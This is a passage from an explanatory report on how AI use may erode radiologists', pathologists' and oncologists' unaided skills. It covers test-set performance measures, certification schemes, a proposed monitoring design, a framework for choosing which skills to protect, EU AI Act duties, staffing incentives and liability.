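PERFORMS also separates beginners from experienced readers. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reports that 59 new readers had a sensitivity of 73% on a difficult set, compared with 86% for 726 experienced ones. The abstract describes the new readers' specificity as lower too, but the figures it gives are 85.9% for the new readers and 83.6% for the others. If the figures are right, the beginners were also slightly stricter about recalling women. The model used earlier for the CT study can separate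 the two effects:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

c = z(specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability (d′) is about 1.7 for the new readers and 2.1 for the experienced ones, while the threshold (c) is 1.07 and 0.98, so most of the gap was in skill. These estimates are rough because they use group averages, but they separate skill from threshold, which a sensitivity score alone cannot do.

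### Whether taking test sets improves reading

Trieu and colleagues report that radiologists who took BREAST sets regularly improved their lesion sensitivity by 20% to 31%. They also report that detection of spiculated masses, which have spiky edges, rose by 20.6% among Vietnamese radiologists who practised on the kinds of cancer they had been missing. Both results come from further test sets, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the test.

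Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, looked for gains in clinical work. They followed 41 readers in New South Wales for two years before and two years after the year in which each first took a BREAST set. Median detection rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 mammograms, which could be chance (p = 0.06). The 28 readers who improved had started lower than the 13 who got worse, as regression to the mean would produce. The study had no comparison group. The team's earlier work had found that participants who read at least 2,000 mammograms a year improved relative to colleagues who took no test sets, but readers who volunteer for tests may be keener to improve anyway.

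The readers whose detection rose had a median test sensitivity of 92.5% and specificity of 66.5%, compared with 85% and 83% for the other readers. Qenam and colleagues note that the two groups seem to have used different thresholds, but they also judge the first group better at detecting cancers because its lesion sensitivity was higher (79% against 61%).

The threshold explanation fits better. Those medians give a similar d′ for both groups (about 1.9 in the group that improved and 2.0 in the other) but a lower c for the group that improved (0.43 versus 0.95). A reader who marks more spots will also mark more cancers, and the two groups barely differed on the score that counts both correct locations and false marks. The readers who found more cancers in practice seem to have been those more willing to recall women.

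Training can also move the threshold the other way. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. Among the 317 readers who took the ordinary sets before and after it, Chen and colleagues found a significantly lower recall rate in the later set. The two ordinary sets contained different cases and there was no comparison group, so the optional set may not have caused the drop. A service that runs such training while introducing AI could easily mistake a stricter threshold for lost skill.

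### Peer review

In peer review, a radiologist checks a colleague's signed report, often when the same patient returns for another scan, and records whether she agrees. Peer review covers ordinary cases, including the report's wording and advice, which test sets mostly ignore. Radiation oncologists can review contours the same way, as in the grading scheme for residents described earlier.

Peer review has the same defect as audit as a measure of unaided skill, because the colleague being reviewed normally had AI when writing the report. If the reviewer can see the same AI marks, both may miss the same cancer and record an agreement. A department could instead have the reviewer assess the colleague's independent first read, with the AI output hidden from both of them.

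Peer review is also limited by small numbers. Suppose colleagues review 500 of a radiologist's reports each year and find serious errors in 2%, or ten reports. By the formula above, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 reviews in each period, or nearly eight years of reviews before the change and nearly eight after. Peer review is better suited to finding individual mistakes that people can learn from.

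### Continuing certification in the United States

The American Board of Radiology certifies American radiologists, radiation oncologists and medical physicists. Most keep their certificates current through an online longitudinal assessment. Diagnostic radiologists and radiation oncologists typically answer 52 questions a year, with one or three minutes for each, according to *Part 3*, a board guide to the requirement. After each question, they see the correct answer and a short explanation. The questions test "walking-around knowledge", which they should have without studying.

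Houck (2025), in *OLA Scoring Provides Accurate Representation of Diplomates' Knowledge*, explains how the board calculates a score:

score = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average rating of those questions − 1

People rate how easy each question is, and a higher rating means an easier question. A radiologist who gets 80% right on questions with an average rating of 60% scores 0.33, or 33% above the minimum standard. A score of zero or more at the end of the five-year cycle is a pass.

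The score uses the latest 200 questions, which take almost four years to accumulate. If the radiologist's true rate of correct answers dropped overnight from 80% to 70%, her average after a year would still be about 77%. Once all the older questions had dropped out, she would score 0.17 and pass comfortably. The assessment can identify people whose knowledge is inadequate, but it is poor at detecting decline. By early 2025, more than 94% of those with a deadline that December had already met the requirement, according to *OLA Tips and Reminders for 2025* (Laszakovits and Wagner, 2025).

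It also tests only part of the job. A three-minute question can test recognition and judgement, but can hardly test searching a CT scan with hundreds of slices or drawing a tumour target. The time limit helps measure unaided skill because it discourages looking things up, although a radiologist complains in Diagnostic Imaging's *Another Take on the OLA for Maintaining Certification* (2026) that it forces people to guess when, in practice, they would look something up.

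People take the assessment remotely, so nothing obvious stops them from asking a chatbot, and the board's guide gives no rule on using AI to answer. But Wagner and Podgorsak (2024) point out in *AI/ChatGPT Will Not Be Used To Generate OLA or Exam Content* that participants agree not to share questions outside the assessment's own interface. Pasting a question into a chatbot would seem to break that agreement. Their stated concern is that questions might leak, which is a separate issue from what a radiologist can do alone.

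The American Board of Internal Medicine has addressed AI more directly. Its comparable assessment is open-book, and its *Internal medicine board meeting summary spring 2026* (2026) records that physicians may use any resource they would consult in practice except another person, with restrictions on copying out full questions. This reasonably tests how physicians work now, but a good score no longer shows what they know without help.

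The American Board of Radiology also does not test how well people supervise AI. It has no questions yet on the clinical use of AI tools. The board says in *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI* that use varies too much between hospitals for it to set a standard level of knowledge. It plans to add such questions once AI is an expected part of good practice.

### A minimal monitoring design

A breast screening service could combine the useful parts of these schemes. Before the service introduces AI, every reader would take two 60-case sets unaided. British services already have years of results for their readers through PERFORMS. Once AI is in use, readers would take two more sets each year with the software off, swapping sets as described above. The service would compare the results with its own baseline instead of with current colleagues, to detect a decline shared by all readers. As in the trial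 proposed earlier, readers who don't yet have the AI could serve as a comparison group.

The service would track each reader's discriminability and threshold separately. In this invented example, a reader's sensitivity falls by 10 points in both cases, but for different reasons.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Discriminability (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 85% | 80% | 1.88 | 0.84 |
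| Later, if she has become stricter | 75% | 88% | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| Later, if she has become worse at telling cancers apart | 75% | 80% | 1.52 | 0.84 |

The stricter reader needs feedback on whom to recall. The other needs practice at finding or recognising cancers, unless she didn't try hard on the test.

Two test sets before and two after are too few to show whether one reader has lost skill. With about 42 cancers and 78 other cases each time, the standard error of a reader's change in d′ is about 0.4, so the drop from 1.88 to 1.52 could easily be chance. For the average change across 30 readers who all changed by the same amount, the standard error would be about 0.07, and a drop of that size would be unmistakable. A service using this design could therefore detect within a year that its readers as a group were losing skill. An individual with a low score should take another test set before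 anyone draws a conclusion. Confidence ratings, as in the trial proposed earlier, would give more information from the same number of cases.

Once a year, the service would also test how well readers catch AI errors. It can find real errors by running its software on cases with known answers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, funded by Lunit, which develops such software, did this with 600 PERFORMS cases that people had already read. The service would then build a test set that includes cancers the software missed and mammograms of healthy women that it wrongly marked. Half of the readers would see the AI output and half would not.

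Suppose readers without AI find 70% of the cancers that the software missed, and readers with AI find 40%. The 30-point gap is automation bias. If the figure without AI drops to 55% on a similar set two years later, the readers themselves have changed. The unaided tests can show whether their threshold for calling a case abnormal has risen or they have become worse at telling cancer from non-cancer.

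The whole programme would take each reader about six hours a year, at two hours a set. British readers already do two sets, so they would spend about two more hours.

Other fields would need different measures. A radiation oncology department that tests clinicians on its library scans could measure their errors beside critical organs. A pathology laboratory could use scanned slides, preferably far more than the ten in the American cytology proficiency test. No published study appears to have used a design like this to look for deskilling. Few fields outside breast screening have a national bank of cases with known answers.

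## Which skills to keep, and who is responsible for them

A department that finds its clinicians losing a skill still has to decide whether the loss matters. It can't protect every skill, because a radiologist who practised 15 tasks without AI for an hour a month each would spend about two working days a month on practice. Doctors have also given up many skills without much regret.

### Skills that medicine has dropped

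Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks many of these losses were harmless. He gives the example, reported in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that many doctors today would struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, something doctors did in the 18th century.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, gave Tanner a more recent example. When young surgeons began training on keyhole and robotic operations, he worried that they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. Cervical screening is perhaps an even better example, because HPV testing removed most of the slide reading and protected women better.

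But in these cases, people rarely needed the old skill to check the new method. Doctors don't need to put an ear to a patient's chest to check a stethoscope, for example. A radiologist checks AI by reading the scan, which is the skill the AI replaces. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, makes this argument to Rosenbluth. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular period, and it can perform worse as conditions change. Even new ceiling lights can make its output completely wrong. Ahmad asks how he would detect such errors if he had lost his own skills.

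Unfamiliar patients can cause the same problem. In a press release, SimonMed (2026), a US imaging company, describes a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. Its developers had trained it on more than 5 million X-rays, yet its sensitivity for lung nodules at SimonMed's centres was 62.6%. After further training on 150,000 of the company's own examinations, sensitivity rose to 80.8%. Specificity fell modestly, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting a nodule. Even so, a clinic using the original version would have needed someone to notice how many nodules it missed.

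A few specialists could do part of this checking for everyone, as defenders of letting skills go can reply. The specialists could find consistent faults by running the software on local scans with known answers, but only the person reading a patient's scan can catch an isolated error on that patient. Wachter also sees a danger during the transition, because a doctor who is used to AI may move to a hospital that doesn't have it.

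Lenharo cites a June 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Worry is poor evidence of actual loss, and Wachter doubts that individual doctors would notice their own decline. Lenharo also describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

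The academic literature is divided too. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles. According to some, certain diagnostic and procedural skills will become less important, while according to one article, physicians should keep at least their present level of practical skill.

### When hospital computers fail

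In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide. Hospitals went back to paper, cancelled appointments and lost normal access to their imaging systems, and some cancer patients had their radiotherapy interrupted.

Cyberattacks like Ireland's are a weaker reason to keep unaided skills than people often suggest. When a whole network goes down, the radiologist loses the scans as well as the AI, so being able to read them alone doesn't help. A radiation oncologist who can contour by hand still needs a planning computer to calculate the dose. In such an outage, a hospital first needs another way to view images and send reports.

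Unaided skill matters more when the AI fails but everything else still works, such as when the developer's server is down. During a day-long outage, a department can postpone routine scans but not a scan for a suspected brain bleed. The argument for keeping unaided skill as a backup is therefore strongest for urgent work.

### How AI compares with specialists

The case for protecting a skill would weaken if AI became much better than specialists at the task. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, September 2025) tested five general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for a newer model, compared with 45% for trainees.

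The same team's second version, released in 2026, has 200 cases and also measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A correct answer given with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum score is 2,000. A model that answers every case with high confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong would score 400. If it answered "I don't know" on 40 of those 80 cases instead, it would score 800.

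According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The main remaining gap is therefore in recognising uncertainty, and a confident wrong answer gives the clinician no sign that it needs checking. The test used deliberately hard cases and general-purpose models rather than the specialised software that most departments use. Developers have released newer models since, and with progress this fast, a department shouldn't treat any decision about which skills to keep as permanent.

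Specialised software can find disease that doctors have not diagnosed. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that AI analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays identified 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, about one for every 2,400 X-rays. But this count doesn't show how many false alarms the software raised, or whether a chest specialist would have spotted the same cancers.

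Average results can hide large differences between clinicians. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some read chest X-rays worse with AI than without it. Neither experience nor subspecialty predicted who would benefit.

### If software reported normal scans alone

SimonMed says it is exploring autonomous chest X-ray reporting by software. Beger and colleagues point out that the breast screening trials don't support autonomous reporting. A radiologist remained accountable throughout MASAI and throughout a British trial that cut human reading by 46% by replacing the second reader with AI.

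If software reported normal scans alone, no clinician would look at those scans, so clinicians' skill could protect the patients only through audits. Suppose an auditor rereads *n* of the scans that the software called normal. If *m* is the share of them with an important missed finding, and *s* is the share of those findings that the auditor recognises, then:

chance of finding at least one miss = 1 − (1 − *m* × *s*)ⁿ

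If the software misses something important in 0.2% of these scans, an auditor who recognises 70% of the misses must reread about 2,100 scans for a 95% chance of finding one. An auditor who recognises 40% must reread about 3,700, so a department that let its auditors' skill fade would have to pay for many more rereadings to have the same chance. Autonomous reading would reduce the number of people who need the skill, but those people would have to be good at it, and they would need practice on ordinary scans, most of which the software would have taken over.

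### A test for any one skill

Whether a skill deserves protection depends on how often the AI fails at the task, whether someone without the skill would notice, what a miss costs and how quickly people could regain the skill. While the AI is running normally, the harm from losing the skill is roughly:

extra harm per year = *N* × *f* × (*k* − *u*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of cases a year and *f* is the share the AI gets wrong. Skilled clinicians catch a share *k* of those errors, people without the skill catch a share *u*, and *h* is the harm from each uncaught error.

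The time needed to regain the skill matters if the AI becomes unavailable:

extra harm per year = *P* × *n* × *R* × *e* × *h*

*P* is the chance of a long withdrawal in any year, *n* the number of cases a week, *R* the number of weeks people need to regain the skill, and *e* the average number of extra errors per case until they do.

Suppose a department has 10,000 cases a year, or about 200 a week, and the AI is wrong in 2% of them. If skilled clinicians catch 60% of its errors and clinicians who have lost the skill catch 20%, losing the skill leaves 80 more errors uncorrected each year. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that the AI is withdrawn for a long period, and that clinicians who have lost the skill need 12 weeks to regain it and make 5 extra errors per 100 cases until then. That adds an average of 12 errors a year.

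In this invented example, ordinary AI errors do far more damage than withdrawals of the software. Being able to relearn a skill in three months is therefore a weak reason to abandon it if the software makes errors every week that only a skilled person would notice.

The table applies the test to four tasks. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these quantities.

| Task | When AI fails | Would someone without the skill notice? | Time to regain the skill | Cost of a miss | Decision |
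|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a lung nodule | Mostly when the nodule touches a vessel or the chest wall | Usually, if the software shows its outline | Hours or days | A wrong conclusion about growth | Let routine measuring go |
| Finding a subtle breast cancer | Rarely with good software | No, because nothing is marked | Probably months | A later diagnosis | Protect |
| Counting dividing cells | When other cells look similar | Seldom | Little for counting, longer for recognising the cells | Sometimes a wrong grade | Let counting go but protect recognition |
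| Defining a tumour target | Often, and some systems don't attempt it | Only obvious errors | Probably months or longer | Untreated cancer at every session | Protect |

Small errors in measuring a nodule can matter. If the software measures a 6 mm nodule as 7 mm, its volume appears to have grown by 59%, because volume depends on the cube of the diameter. Radiologists can see when the software's outline has spilled onto a blood vessel, though their own measurements can easily vary by a millimetre. Checking the outline also keeps them in practice at judging where the nodule ends.

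In breast cancer screening, the case for keeping readers' skill could weaken as software improves. In a hypothetical programme with 800 cancers a year, skilled readers find 70% of the cancers that the software misses and less skilled readers find 40%. If the software misses 10% of all cancers, losing that skill would mean 24 fewer cancers detected a year. If it misses 2%, the loss would be about five. At some point, a programme might reasonably decide that its readers' time would do more good elsewhere. But it would need either skilled readers or years of follow-up to know how often the software misses a cancer.

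A pathologist who lets software count dividing cells still has to catch its mistakes. It sometimes misses dividing cells, so she should examine part of the tissue without the software's marks, especially when the count is close to the boundary between two grades.

Defining a tumour target is the skill that most deserves protected practice. An oncologist who is out of practice might notice a contour that runs into bone, but she would be less likely to notice that the software had left out a group of lymph nodes, because that requires knowing that the particular cancer tends to spread there. The skill also takes a long time to learn. The head and neck residents described earlier still seem to have made many serious errors in their third year of specialty training.

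### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act relate to clinicians' skills, but none expressly requires anyone to stay competent without AI. Article 4 covers AI literacy, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened it from 27 July 2026. Developers and the organisations that use their software must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by running a course on how the software works, even if nobody read a scan without it.

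Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret the output, override it and stop the system (*EU AI Act human oversight*). Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias. But clinicians who can override the software won't necessarily know when to do so.

Article 26 is the most relevant to hospitals. It requires them to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Someone who can't read a mammogram is probably not competent to oversee software that reads mammograms. But the paragraph that sets this requirement doesn't specify how a hospital should test competence, or whether staff must also be competent without the software.

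Hospitals also have a long time to prepare. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most diagnostic imaging AI counts as high-risk because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. For these products, Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter for some public hospitals.

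The rules could still change. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Article 14 need not also apply. It can't use this power to limit Article 26. However, Taylor Wessing describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

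### What professional bodies and older rules require

Professional guidance is more specific in a few cases, such as the Royal College of Radiologists' advice on contouring by hand and the American Society of Cytopathology's advice on reviewing whole slides. Radiology societies have concentrated more on teaching clinicians about AI and its risks. This knowledge is useful, but a clinician who knows how AI fails can still be out of practice at reading scans.

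Some older rules come closer to requiring unaided skill, notably the PERFORMS test sets and the American cytology test. Minimum reading volumes protect that skill less than they appear to. The US minimum for mammograms counts readings made with or without AI, so a radiologist could meet it without ever reading a mammogram without AI.

Schuitmaker and colleagues found no agreement on who should set the standards for physicians who use AI. Specialty bodies seem best placed to name the tasks that clinicians must still be able to do alone, since they know the work and already run examinations. They should name specific tasks, because under a general duty to "maintain competence" everyone can assume that daily work with AI is enough. Hospitals have to provide the time and arrange the tests, and developers need to tell hospitals where the software fails.

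### How pay and staffing discourage practice

A radiologist who is paid per report loses income when she practices reading scans without AI. Suppose she earns $40 a report and reads ten scans an hour with AI but eight without it. One unaided hour a week costs her $80, or about $3,700 over a 46-week year. Much of the benefit goes to future patients, and to her next employer if she moves. A hospital could cover her loss by paying her usual hourly earnings for protected practice sessions, though managers would then have to justify the expense.

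Staffing cuts create a similar problem. Suppose ten radiologists can just handle a department's work, and AI reduces their reading time by 20%, so that eight could do it. If they read 10% of scans unaided for practice, the department needs the equivalent of 8.2 radiologists. It can cover the extra fifth of a post if it plans for it. But if managers have already cut the team to eight, everyone has to work 2.5% longer to fit in the practice, and they will probably drop it first when someone is ill.

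Beger and colleagues disagree about whether AI will lead to such cuts. Each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi expects demand for imaging to grow enough to require more radiologists, while Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer. Agten imagines a profession split into tiers, in which a large remote workforce checks AI reports quickly for little more than a trainee's pay. These are informed guesses, but Agten's would be the worst for diagnostic skill, because the people responsible for catching AI errors would rarely read a scan from scratch.

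Even without cuts, a shortage of radiologists could also leave too little time for practice. Beger and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall in the UK. Some readers of their job descriptions pointed out that when digital image archives and voice recognition made radiologists faster, departments used the time saved to read more scans. If the same happens with AI, there will be time for practice only where departments reserve it in advance.

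### Who is liable for a missed error

The clinician who signs a report usually answers for it, even if software drafted it. In a negligence claim, courts generally ask whether she acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. This gives her a reason to stay skilled, but also to follow the software. If she overrules an AI mark that turns out to be correct, there will be a record that she ignored a warning. Two radiologists in Kim's aneurysm experiment described this pressure.

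The manufacturer may be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured patient can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but she still has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer might argue that every detection tool misses some cancers and that it had instructed radiologists to check the whole image.

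Beger and colleagues ask what should happen when a radiologist could not reasonably have caught the AI's error. They note that liability rules for AI-generated reports are still being developed. The question is harder if she would have caught the error five years earlier, before her hospital moved all her work to AI and gave her no time to practise without it. Holding only her responsible would be unfair, because she doesn't control the staffing or the software settings. Hospitals should therefore record how much unaided practice they offer, so that a court or regulator can judge whether she had a realistic chance to keep the skill.
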